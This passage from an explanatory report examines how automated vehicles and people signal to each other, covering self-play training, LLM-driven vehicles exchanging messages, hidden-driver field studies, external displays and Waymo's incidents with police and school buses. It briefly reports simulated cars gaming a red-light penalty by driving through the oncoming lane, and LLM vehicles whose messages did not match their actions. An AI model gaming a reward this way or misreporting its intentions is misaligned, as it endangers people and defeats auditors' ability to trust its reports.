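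Their treatment of pedestrians was also unusual. When a pedestrian waited at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. Passing behind avoids a collision in a simulator where pedestrians keep walking along a fixed path, but a real pedestrian might stop or step back on seeing a car that wasn't slowing down.

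Cars trained with rewards can also learn a rule too literally. The cars lost points for crossing a line in their own lane while the light was red. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane.

Later systems make the practice more varied. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own way of moving and its own rewards. The simulated pedestrians in such a system can adapt to cars, but they still learn from other programs, not from people.

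### Have machines learned gestures or lamps this way?

The closest evidence comes from Pal and colleagues, who gave each simulated car a two-valued signal, meant to mimic a turn indicator, that a car behind could receive. As the sensors became less reliable, the signal correlated more strongly with the sender's direction and next action. A lamp-like signal can therefore acquire a meaning through practice in simulated traffic. But these measurements cover only the sender, so they don't show how much the receiving car relied on the signal.

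The same work shows how arbitrary such a meaning can be. The simulated traffic lights had three states but no colours, and the researchers had to watch each trained program to work out which state it treated as red. Three states can be matched to three colours in six ways, so if all were equally likely, two programs trained separately would agree only one time in six.

No published experiment seems to have had a program learn the human meaning of a wave or a headlight flash through self-play. Current simulators mostly rule it out. The cars in Tartu could only steer, accelerate and brake, and they observed other road users as moving boxes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes self-play from camera-like images, which could show a raised arm, but the simulated pedestrians would also need a reason to raise one.

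Machines can't learn a signal from a penalty for departing from recorded driving if the recordings leave that signal out. Even if the recordings included headlights, 30 minutes of driving, or about 200 scenes, would be too little. If each scene contained one encounter like those that Lee and colleagues observed, all 200 together would include an average of 0.6 headlight flashes.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's communication game gives some reason to think that more data would help. A speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go to that landmark. There are at least 6,840 incompatible codes with one symbol per landmark, and agents from separately trained pairs did badly together. Imitation was enough for a new speaker, who only had to match three goals to three symbols. It failed for a new listener, who also had to learn how to reach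 the goal, but combining a small number of observations with self-play worked. Similarly, a car might learn when to flash its lights by copying drivers, but need practice to respond well to a flash.

### Vehicles that talk to one another

Vehicles can also exchange messages by radio. If the messages are in a human language, the programs don't have to invent a code from scratch. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) put language models in control of simulated vehicles that could send each other English messages every half second. After a failure caused by poor cooperation, the models held a debriefing. One proposed a strategy for all the vehicles, the others commented, and each kept a summary for the next attempt.

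The table gives collision rates for four of the six situations tested. "Reflection" means each vehicle reviewed its own mistakes without discussing them.

| | Silent, no practice | Silent, after reflection | Messages, no practice | Messages, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 93% | 77% | 86% | 7% |
| Overtaking by negotiation | 90% | 33% | 88% | 3% |
| Merging onto a highway | 100% | 15% | 67% | 7% |
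| Leaving a highway | 33% | 33% | 53% | 18% |

Being able to exchange messages helped the vehicles little by itself, and it made leaving the highway more dangerous. Debriefing produced the lowest collision rates in all four situations. But the researchers didn't test vehicles that debriefed and then drove without exchanging messages, so the experiment can't separate the value of the messages from the value of agreeing on a plan beforehand, which strangers on the road have no chance to do.

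The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would cooperate without practice. GPT-4o mini took about ten seconds to make each half-second decision, while a much smaller model trained on its successful drives took between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds.

The vehicles had trouble interpreting long messages and gradually switched to short ones such as "hold" and "go". These are still English words, but a human driver who heard only "go" might not know whether it meant "you go" or "I'm going". The headlight flash has the same ambiguity. Cui and colleagues didn't test the messages with human drivers.

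### Can anyone check a learned code?

Learned messages are often criticised as unstable and hard to audit, and this is largely true of codes that programs invent from nothing. Another training run can produce a different code. Even Other-Play didn't remove every private convention in Hanabi, where one agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Developers can stop a code from changing by ending training before release, and they can inspect a small code fairly easily. Hu, Lerer and colleagues tabulated how their agents responded to each hint over 1,000 games, which showed what the hints had come to mean. A developer could make a similar table for a two-valued lamp, but would need to check the code again after any retraining.

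Open-ended English is easier to read but harder to test completely, since nobody can list every possible message. A readable message can also be misleading. In one of the methods that Cui and colleagues compared with their own, a vehicle's messages didn't always match what it then did, so an audit has to compare messages with movements.

A safer design would give vehicles a short list of messages with fixed meanings and let them learn only when to send each one. Different manufacturers could then use the same list, and an auditor could check whether a vehicle that sent "I'll wait" waited.

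## Do people read an automated vehicle as they read a human driver?

Pedestrians treat a car that seems to have no driver much like any other car, as long as it slows and stops in the usual way. The evidence comes mainly from field experiments in which a hidden person drove the car. Pedestrians sometimes look at a driver's face and hands for confirmation, so engineers have designed lamps, screens and sounds to replace those cues when no driver is visible. In experiments, people often like these displays and cross sooner when they see one, but on real streets many decide to cross before they notice the display.

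### Cars with a hidden driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat. The driver wore a wire frame under a seat cover, looked out through dark fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had sensors on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". The researchers filmed 67 people who encountered it at a car park exit and a traffic circle on the Stanford campus. Of the 30 they interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 believed it was driving itself.

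Nearly everyone walked in front of the car as usual. Only two people clearly avoided it by walking around it, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster and stopped later. On that day the car also moved off briefly after a full stop, just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Some people then hesitated, slowed down and looked again for a driver. The car had seemed to be waiting for them, and they could see nobody who could confirm whether it still was.

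The researchers had no comparison group that met the same car with a visible driver, so they can't tell how much of this hesitation was due to the empty driver's seat. A human driver who did the same thing would presumably have unsettled people too.

Movement was also the main cue in a larger British study. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) drove a car with a hidden driver around the University of Nottingham and filmed 520 pedestrians at four crossing points. The car always gave way, and only four people crossed behind it. In 50 of 62 survey answers about what mattered most in deciding to cross, people named the vehicle's speed, distance or position.

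Other studies find that people behave somewhat differently around cars that appear automated. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, ran a hidden-driver study with 130 people in the Netherlands and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met the car. Lee and Domeyer describe a study by Harkin and colleagues (2025) at a German junction with traffic lights, where pedestrians and cyclists set off sooner in front of an apparently automated car and turned their heads towards it more often. Only 18.7% of them correctly identified it as automated, so either that minority reacted strongly or something else about the car caused the difference.

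Many people don't notice when a vehicle seems to have no driver. Berge, De Winter and colleagues (2024) tested this in the Netherlands with a hidden driver, in *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*. Lee and Domeyer report that 30% of the cyclists noticed the apparent lack of a driver unprompted, and 98% did once the researchers prompted them.

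People's expectations may matter more than what they see. In a driving simulator, Mohammad and colleagues (2024) gave automated and human-driven cars identical movements, and participants overtook both in the same way. They also point out that studies tended to find a difference when researchers told participants about automated vehicles beforehand, and often found none when they didn't. A driver who knows that a vehicle is automated may start with different expectations, for example that it is sure to yield.

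In all the hidden-driver studies, a person did the braking. The studies therefore show that people can read human driving without seeing the driver, but not that they can read how software drives. Software may brake at different moments or, like the simulated cars in Tartu, pass behind a walking pedestrian without stopping.

For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people who regularly encountered real driverless cars in American cities. The most common reactions people described were being more cautious, letting the car pass, and waving or staring at it. So even people with experience said they treated these cars differently, although interviews can't show how large the difference is or how much of it comes from the way the cars drive.

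### The empty seat and the passenger

Some people still look for a face in an automated vehicle, although few road users rely on a driver's gestures in ordinary traffic. swiss.tech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* describes a two-day field study by the Swiss research institute Empa, in which older pedestrians in particular sought eye contact with somebody responsible for the vehicle. Some of the Americans whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had looked for eye contact even when no operator was on board.

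A passenger in an automated vehicle can confuse pedestrians more than an empty seat can. In a human-driven car, the person who waves also controls the brakes, so a wave is evidence of what the car will do. Suppose 20% of drivers who yield wave, and 1% of those who don't yield. A pedestrian who gives a car a 50% chance of yielding should raise that to 95% after a wave. But a passenger in an automated vehicle who is waving to a friend or operating a gesture-controlled screen does so equally often whether or not the vehicle is about to yield, so the pedestrian's estimate should stay at 50%.

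Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues, in *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*, tested whether people ignore such gestures. In an online experiment, 59 Americans watched videos of a car that approached and stopped. The researchers told them that the car was driving itself and that the person inside could be doing anything. This person waved, made a stop gesture or did neither. A screen on the front of the car read "Stopping", read "Cross" or was absent, and the researchers explained the message before each video. Each participant saw all nine combinations and said whether they would cross:

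| Person in the car | Would cross during the approach | Would cross once the car had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No gesture | 28% | 93% |
| Wave | 40% | 98% |
| Stop gesture | 22% | 77% |

Participants followed the gestures even though they knew the person wasn't driving. They rated what they had based their decision on, from 1 (the person) to 7 (the display). When the display showed "Cross" and the person made no gesture, the average rating was 6.1. It fell to 3.6 when the person also waved, although the wave and the display agreed.

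The stop gesture caused the most confusion when the screen read "Cross", and less when it read "Stopping". This makes sense because "Cross" and a raised palm ask the pedestrian to do opposite things, whereas "Stopping" only describes what the car is doing. Participants saw the vehicle as less in control when the person was in the driver's seat, and a stop gesture from there discouraged crossing more than one from another seat.

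A pedestrian who wrongly obeys a stop gesture only loses time. The wave is more worrying because it made people more willing to step out while the car was still moving. All the cars in the videos stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have followed a wave in front of a car that wasn't going to stop.

### Moving so as to inform

If people rely on movement anyway, an automated vehicle could choose movements that are easy to interpret. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a lane change in which a driver cares about safety, speed, comfort and two kinds of information. "Pride" is what the driver's movement shows another driver about how determined the first is to change lanes. "Inquiry" is what the first driver expects to learn about the other from the other's response.

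The amount that a movement tells the other driver is:

information = Σ P(intention | movement) × ln [P(intention | movement) / P(intention)]

Suppose the other driver thinks a lane change is 50% likely. A slight drift that raises that estimate to 60% conveys 0.02 nats of information, and a clear one that raises it to 90% conveys 0.37. The model also accounts for how safe and useful the resulting position would be.

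Inquiry has epistemic value because the other driver's response reveals information. For example, suppose half of all drivers are accommodating and half are stubborn. If a driver who wants to change lanes slows beside a gap, and 90% of accommodating drivers make room but only 20% of stubborn ones do, the response reveals an average of 0.28 nats of information about which type the other driver is. If the driver carries on without slowing and the figures are 15% and 10%, the response reveals only 0.003 nats. In one recorded lane change, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second before moving over, much as the human driver had done. A version without communication kept its lane and sped up.

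The researchers fitted the model to recordings of American highway traffic. For lane changes the driver had to make, the average error in the predicted position after three seconds fell from 1.72 to 1.46 metres. For optional lane changes, it fell from 1.15 to 1.07 metres. The researchers split each encounter into 50 scenes, fitted the model to 35 and tested it on the other 15. The test therefore shows how well the model predicts the rest of an encounter partly used to fit it, which is easier than predicting a new driver.

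The fitted model also suggests that people are rather reluctant to reveal their intentions, since the average weight on pride was negative. A vehicle that copied human lane changes faithfully would also show this reluctance. Designers who want an automated vehicle to be easy to read might do better to make it more expressive than the average driver.

Nobody has tested the model with an automated vehicle. In the simulator experiment, ten drivers met in pairs, so people drove both cars. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that the same patterns should apply between people and machines, but this experiment can't confirm it. Even among people, the link between the model's measure of pride and how clearly drivers felt they had expressed themselves was statistically uncertain with so few drivers. The two rose together only at low levels of pride.

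An informative movement must also be large enough to notice. In a simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, automated cars signaled their intention by briefly slowing down. These "nudges" had no effect on which gaps drivers accepted or how fast they responded. Lee and Domeyer suggest that the drivers may not have been able to perceive the nudges in the simulator.

### Lamps, screens and faces

An external display can give information that movement can't, at least in principle. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on such displays from 2014 to 2025. They counted how many examined each kind:

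| Kind of display | Publications | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 163 | A strip or band that glows or moves |
| Screen | 153 | Words or symbols on the vehicle |
| Human-like features | 47 | Animated eyes or a smile |
| Sound | 44 | A tone or a spoken message |
| Projection | 37 | A path or zebra crossing on the road |
| Device worn or carried by the pedestrian | 27 | A message on a phone or in special glasses |
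| Roadside equipment | 15 | A signal in the kerb or on a post |
| Moving parts | 7 | A mechanical arm |

Most researchers now agree that a display should describe what the vehicle is doing instead of telling people what to do. Everyone nearby can see an instruction such as "Cross", including somebody in the path of another car. Emily and the driver in the side road had the same problem with a headlight flash. Lee and Domeyer summarise international guidance that a display should also match the vehicle's movement and use no more than three messages. The guidance leaves open whether vehicles need a display at all.

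The Nottingham study tested how clear displays are at first sight on a real road. One display was a face that looked around, smiled and said "I am giving way" in a speech bubble. Another showed a picture of a car and the words "giving way". The third was a strip of light above the windscreen, on which a patch of light moved from side to side like an eye and blinked when the car yielded. Survey respondents rated the one they had seen:

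| | Face | Car symbol | Light strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the message clear | 15 of 23 | 14 of 23 | At most 3 of 18 |
| Felt confident of its meaning | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 4 of 18 |
| Trusted it | 12 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 5 of 18 |

These figures give little reason to prefer a face, though Large and colleagues see promise in the human-like design. The car symbol did about as well, and both displays spelled out their meaning in English, while the light strip had no words. The two displays were also lower down, on the front of the car, where people could see them more easily. And the ratings measure how clear people found a message, not how many understood it correctly.

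Most people also noticed the display too late to use it. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 saw it before they decided and 10 said it influenced them. The face held people's attention longest, with glances averaging 2.9 seconds compared with 1.9 with no display, and people took about a second longer to cross. Some stopped to take photographs. This may be harmless at a quiet campus crossing, but elsewhere a pedestrian looking at the face isn't watching the next lane.

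### Learning a display over time

A light strip that puzzles people at first could become obvious with practice, as turn indicators presumably did. Tran and colleagues found only 13 publications, about 2% of the total, that examined familiarity, novelty or how common displays are. They considered a meta-analysis of the field but decided against it because the experiments measured too many different things. There is therefore no good estimate of how many encounters people need before a display becomes obvious.

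In theory, a display should be easier to learn than a driver's headlight flash. The software can show it every time the vehicle yields and at no other time, and the pedestrian immediately sees whether the vehicle stops. Someone who starts with no expectations and sees the vehicle stop all ten times the display appears should put the chance of a stop next time at 92%. But if people notice the display in only 17 of 43 encounters, they will need about 25 encounters to see it ten times.

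That learning may not carry over to another company's vehicle. Under Hawkins and colleagues' two-level theory, ten vehicles from the same fleet are more like one partner met ten times than ten different partners, because they all run the same software. A pedestrian who has learned that a blinking strip means "I'm yielding" on one company's cars has much less reason to expect it to mean the same on a competitor's. This is the best argument for a common standard, especially for lights, whose meaning is arbitrary.

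Culture raises a similar problem. Words depend on language and symbols can depend on local custom. An abstract light needs no translation, but people everywhere have to learn what it means. Tran and colleagues found ten publications on culture, though they may have missed some because they checked only titles and abstracts for this topic. Lee and Domeyer describe only one comparison of countries, which found that Australians felt more positive than Britons about meeting automated vehicles. That study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether a display means the same thing in different countries.

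The same display can affect different road users differently. In an online questionnaire with pictures, Brill and colleagues (2024) found that displays made pedestrians more willing to cross but had no such effect on cyclists.

### When a display is wrong

Only 14 of the 620 publications looked at malfunctions, misleading signals or excessive trust. An experiment by Lau and colleagues (2024), which Lee and Domeyer summarise, shows why these problems matter. Participants in a virtual street encountered vehicles with no display, a fixed display showing that the vehicle was automated, or a changing display that also signalled that the vehicle was yielding. People started crossing earliest and felt safest with the changing display. But when it appeared on a vehicle that didn't yield, 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely, while nobody did with the fixed display or no display.

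Three people are too few for a precise figure, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%. The result still fits the simulated crossing where a false yield signal led the other driver to accelerate. People act on a display before the vehicle's movement is clear, which saves time but also makes an error dangerous.

Even very rare errors would add up. Suppose a display wrongly signals that the vehicle is yielding in one of every 100,000 encounters, and someone crosses unsafely in a tenth of those cases. A fleet with ten million encounters a week would then cause ten unsafe crossings a week. These numbers are invented, and emergency braking should prevent many of the collisions, but a company would need to know the real numbers before relying on such a display.

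A correct message can also do harm if it comes too late. Gwak and colleagues (2025) had drivers in a simulator meet a convoy of automated trucks merging onto a motorway. When a display announced the automated trucks only as the merge began, drivers found it harder to avoid them and made more risky moves, such as abrupt lane changes. An announcement 300 metres before the merging lane made the trucks easier to avoid without making drivers less safe.

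### Why displays do better in virtual reality

According to Tran and colleagues, experiments in virtual reality tend to produce clear, positive results for displays, while trials with physical prototypes and hidden drivers are more mixed. This is partly because researchers often record reaction times and correct answers in the laboratory, but in real traffic they often have to ask people for their impressions.

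Attention probably explains much of the rest. A typical virtual experiment has one pedestrian waiting for one car, so the participant has little else to look at. If a display lets people who notice it decide one second sooner, but only 17 of 43 notice it in time, as in Nottingham, the average gain is 0.4 seconds instead of a full second. Participants in headsets also lack the reasons people have to hurry or take care on a real street, such as being late or fearing an injury.

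Real deployments would be the best test, but only ten of the 620 publications studied vehicles in ordinary service or in tests on public roads.

### What is on the road, and what the rules allow

The displays in use are much plainer than those in research papers. In 2020, Waymo fitted a dome of lights to the roofs of its cars to help passengers find their car. By 2023, Tran and colleagues report, the dome could also show symbols to warn others that a pedestrian was crossing or that someone was getting in or out. It could also warn cyclists that a door was about to open. Most of these messages don't tell the people reading them whether the car will yield to them.

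Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself. The lamps don't show what the car will do next, but they help people interpret the car's other cues, much as a sign naming the place helps a driver who knows two local customs choose between them. A pedestrian who sees turquoise has reason to ignore a wave from the driver's seat. The lamps could also have unwelcome effects, such as people stepping out sooner because they expect automated cars always to stop.

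Other companies do not use a special display. The review found no widely used display on the cars of the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai, which signal mainly through their movement. Zoox, an American robotaxi company, uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators.

The rules are mostly about lamps, and few of them mention automated vehicles. As they stood in the sources that Tran and colleagues collected in 2025:

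- **Singapore** had the only law in force specifically for automated vehicles. It covers trials and lets the authorities require distinctive lighting that shows when a vehicle is driving itself.
- **China** had drafted a national standard for such marker lamps but not adopted it.
- **The United States and Canada** limited the colour, position, brightness and flashing of all exterior lamps, which rules out many research designs.
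- **United Nations lighting rules** allowed vehicles to project symbols onto the road only in white.

International standards bodies had also published voluntary guidance. Regulators had mainly dealt with lamps that show who is driving, and no rule in the review sets a common signal for "I'm giving way".

### Are external displays needed?

Critics of displays on automated vehicles say they are unnecessary because people can already tell what they need to know from a vehicle's movement. They add that displays compete for attention, encourage people to rely on them too much, and come in too many designs for road users to learn them all. Supporters reply that a display can confirm what a movement means before the movement is obvious, and can replace eye contact. They think displays could even make automated vehicles easier to understand than human drivers.

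The Nottingham study offers support for both sides. Most pedestrians used the car's movement to decide whether to cross, and many hadn't noticed a display until they were crossing. But when the researchers asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate, 25 of 35 answers named something explicit, such as a gesture, a light or a sound. People evidently want an explicit signal even though they can manage without one, at least at a marked crossing in front of a car that is driven cautiously.

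Tran and colleagues think the question is too broad and that it is more useful to ask when a display helps, whom it helps and what form it should take. They compare displays with turn signals and brake lights, which people once considered optional additions to hand signals. They suggest a small set of basic signals, the same everywhere, with extra signals for particular places or groups, such as people with disabilities.

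On the present evidence, the critics have the better case at ordinary crossings, where the vehicle can brake early to show that it is yielding. The supporters' argument is stronger when movement no longer shows what a vehicle will do. If an automated vehicle and a human driver have both stopped at the parked vans, a lamp that clearly meant "I'll wait" could prevent the kind of deadlock that signals resolved in the simulated crossing. But 424 of the 620 publications deal with pedestrians and only 73 with drivers, so researchers have studied encounters like this one much less.

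## Does a mapping taken from human traffic still hold when the receiver is a machine?

A program that learns from recordings of ordinary traffic learns how people signal to other people. People may signal differently to a car with an empty driver's seat, or not at all. There is little evidence on this, mainly one small experiment in virtual reality and a series of incidents in American cities where driverless taxis failed to follow signals from police officers, firefighters and school buses.

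### What an empty seat does to the estimates

In Bayes' rule for the signal-to-intent mapping, the situation includes the receiver. P(signal | intent, situation) is how often people with a given intention send a signal to that kind of receiver, so a frequency taken from human traffic may be wrong when the receiver is a machine.

Here is an invented example. Of the pedestrians waiting at a kerb, 30% intend to let the approaching car go first. Some of them wave it on, and a few of the others happen to make a movement that looks the same. The last two columns show two ways in which an empty seat could change this:

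| | Human driver | Empty seat: fewer real waves | Empty seat: fewer movements of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding pedestrians who wave | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Others who make the same movement | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that someone who waves will yield | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| Chance that someone who doesn't wave will yield | 21% | 29% | 28% |

In the middle column, a vehicle that still used the human figures would put the probability that a waving pedestrian meant to let it pass at 90%, when the correct figure is 52%. It could then drive on in front of people who were about to cross. In the last column, both rates have fallen by the same factor, so a wave is as informative as before and only the absence of a wave is less informative. Rarer signals are therefore a problem mainly if their rate falls by a larger factor for some intentions than for others.

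Movements that look like traffic gestures but mean something else could also become more common. Some of the Americans Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said they wave at driverless cars, and someone who waves at a car because it is a novelty isn't offering to give way.

The prior, meaning the share of pedestrians who plan to let the vehicle go first, can change too. If pedestrians expect automated vehicles always to stop, fewer will plan to yield. If the prior fell from 30% to 10%, only 69% of waves would indicate yielding, even if people signalled exactly as they do to human drivers.

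### Raising a hand to an automated car

In *I See Your Gesture*, Epke, Kooijman and de Winter (2021) tested what people do when a gesture can make an automated car stop. Their 26 participants, all students or doctoral candidates at Delft, wore a headset and a motion-tracking suit. They stood on a virtual kerb at a pedestrian crossing while cars approached at 50 km/h, and took one step forward when they felt safe to cross.

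Each participant did 40 trials in four blocks. In two blocks, they could choose to raise a hand to show that they wanted to cross. In two blocks, one with gestures and one without, the car displayed "I SEE YOU" when it began to brake for them. The car responded to a raised hand only when it was between 50 and 30 metres away, and in half the trials it didn't respond.

Participants raised a hand in about 70% of the trials in which they could. When the car yielded, the display led them to lower it sooner, on average 2.9 seconds after the car passed the 50-metre mark instead of 3.7. Epke and colleagues don't report when people stepped forward, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have crossed earlier. They do report what people thought of each arrangement:

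| | No communication | Display only | Gesture only | Gesture and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of predicting a car that yielded (0–10) | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Difficulty of predicting a car that didn't yield (0–10) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Sureness of being seen by a car that yielded (0–10) | 6.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Average preference (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

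People liked the combination best, but they barely preferred the gesture alone to no communication. When the car drove on without stopping, people also found it harder to predict if they had been able to gesture. Someone who raises a hand and gets no reply can't tell whether the car has missed the gesture or isn't going to stop.

The design probably made gestures less popular than they could have been, because raising a hand did not make the car more likely to stop. The chance was 50%, the same as in the blocks without gestures.

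The 70% is far above the 5% of pedestrians Lee and colleagues saw gesture on real streets. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Epke and colleagues told participants about the gesture and some may have been trying it out. But the difference suggests that people signal more when they think it will work. If a company announced that its cars stop for a raised hand, more people would raise one, and the company's earlier data on gestures would be out of date. Epke and colleagues also warn that people might eventually raise a hand and cross without waiting for the car to respond.

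A car could also respond to gestures that nobody made. The system registered a raised hand in about 3% of the trials in which participants weren't supposed to gesture. If 5% of pedestrians gestured to a car and the system wrongly detected a gesture from 3% of the rest, more than a third of its detections would be false.

### Shouting at a car with nobody in it

By July 2026, Waymo was running driverless taxis in 11 American cities, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). People sometimes address these cars as if someone were at the wheel. A video in Futurism's *Immovable Object* shows an onlooker shouting "Go!" at a Waymo that blocked a street in Austin, Texas, as emergency crews tried to reach a mass shooting. A driver who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos that didn't move when the light turned green finally called the police, according to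 *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*.

These are anecdotes, and there seem to be no published counts of how often people honk at driverless cars, obstruct them or test them. Such counts would be useful because people may treat the cars according to what they have learned to expect. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how Waymos used to wait for any car that reached a stop sign at the same time, but now drive more assertively. Anyone who had learned to go first would have to unlearn it. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives within days, much faster than human customs change.

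### Officers, fire crews and school buses

Official signals should be the easiest for a machine to interpret. Waymo (2024) said its cars can respond to emergency workers' hand signals in real time. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, confirmed on a closed course that the cars could recognise officers' instructions.

They have been less reliable on the streets of Austin. The Austin Chronicle reports that in the early hours of 1 March 2026, four or five Waymos had stopped at a second spot, a junction near the shooting, with ambulances queuing behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistants. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that these assistants can send the cars guidance but don't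 drive them.

William White, a police lieutenant in Austin, told the city council that automated vehicles follow traffic lights more than officers. That can't fully explain this case, because the light must have been green at some point and the cars still didn't go. They may not have detected the gestures, or may have detected them and classified moving as unsafe. San Francisco's fire chief has also complained that the cars freeze by default, according to Askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

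Other incidents give a better idea of what went wrong. The table combines news reports with recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator:

| Incident | What the cars did | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signals in Austin, March 2026 | Stayed where they were | Unclear |
| Officer at a junction, recall of November 2026 | Followed the officer, then failed to stay stopped | Not keeping to the instruction |
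| School buses, recall of December 2025 | Stopped, then set off while the bus was still signalling | Not keeping to the instruction |
| Freeway construction zones, recall of July 2026 | Drove into the zone at speed | Not recognising the zone, or giving other hazards priority |

The November recall followed a collision. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had evidently detected the officer and understood at least part of the message, but it apparently lacked a way to keep applying the message while it couldn't see the officer.

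Suppose a car estimates a 95% probability that an officer wants it to stop, and then a lorry drives between them. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should stay at 95%, because the lorry would hide a raised palm whether or not the order still stands. If the car's software didn't account for the lorry, and assumed a 90% chance of seeing the palm during a "stop" and a 5% chance otherwise, the estimate would fall to 67% after one look without a visible palm and 17% after two. Claims Journal gives no technical cause for the collision, so this is only one possible explanation.

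The school bus failures were similar. An American school bus signals traffic to stop with flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from its side. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm. The company had also designed its cars not to hold up buses, and this aim may have conflicted with the duty to wait.

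In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the construction-zone incidents to cars that failed to recognise the zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Better recognition would fix only the first problem.

All these cases came to light because something went wrong. Austin has logged 248 incidents with automated vehicles since 2023, but these include collisions and stalled cars as well as ignored officers, and the city hasn't verified them independently. Nobody seems to have published how often the cars follow an officer correctly. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That can be true despite the failures to obey officers, because cars rarely encounter an officer directing traffic and most such failures don't end in a crash.

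### Has retraining helped?

The longest record of attempted fixes involves school buses. By November 2025, Waymos had illegally passed stopped buses in Austin 19 times that school year. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo updated its software that month and collected data on the district's buses in December, but the violations continued. "The Waymos were not learning," a school police official told the newspaper, adding that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

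In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update of late 2025 had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A fix that worked properly should have left very few violations, but the count alone doesn't show that this one had no effect. If an update halved the rate of violations while the fleet passed four times as many stopped buses, the number of violations would double. A fair test would compare violations per thousand stopped buses before and after the update.

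Waymo finished its update for handling officers at junctions on 6 November 2026, about two weeks before it filed the recall for all 4,488 of its vehicles. There has been little time to see whether the update works. The company had no fix yet for closed freeway lanes, and it took its cars off freeways.

Another option is to teach the people who signal, though no company can train every pedestrian. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person. This could bring P(signal | intent), the likelihood in Bayes' rule, closer to the software's estimate, for example if officers learn to make larger gestures and stay in view. But training can also create false common ground. White complained that the cars often miss hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told emergency workers. An officer who expects a car to recognize a signal may spend minutes waving at it before trying anything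 else.

### Meeting a custom for the first time

In a "traffic break", a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, a motoring journalist, moved to California without knowing the term. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused at first by the sight, but says it seemed obvious to slow down and stay behind. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo met a traffic break near San Francisco and edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars. It fell back in line after officers closed the gap, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

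Neither newcomer needed a table entry for this signal. Hogan's world model was enough, because police officers who block a road rarely want anyone to drive around them. A vehicle entering another country will meet many unfamiliar signals, and a good world model should help it respond to them cautiously.

A familiar signal, such as a headlight flash, can have a different meaning abroad, and caution alone is not enough to deal with this. Software that can track an arm in Texas can probably track one in Germany, but it may have to link the same movement to a different intention. A program trained on the eight standard commands of Chinese traffic police would need new labels for European officers' gestures.

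Machines have two advantages over a driver who moves abroad. They can use the country they are in to determine which of two known customs applies, and they can pool their experience. At the rate that Lee and colleagues recorded, a fleet of 100 cars with 100 encounters each per day would see about 29 headlight flashes a day. A human newcomer who starts with the wrong expectation might need 130 flashes to learn the local custom reasonably well. The fleet would see that many in less than five days.

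This is a calculation, not a result from a service that has moved abroad. The flashes would also still have to be informative. If the company collected them with an employee visible behind the wheel, it would learn how local drivers signal to a person, and it would have to check the figures again with the seat empty.

### Whose gestures must a vehicle obey?

The law gives some people's signals more weight than others'. The *Convention on Road Traffic* puts officials' instructions above traffic lights, and in Britain *The Highway Code* also requires drivers to obey traffic wardens and the signs of school crossing patrols. American states have their own rules. According to the City of Austin, automated vehicles in Texas must be able to follow all applicable traffic laws, and cities can't add their own rules.

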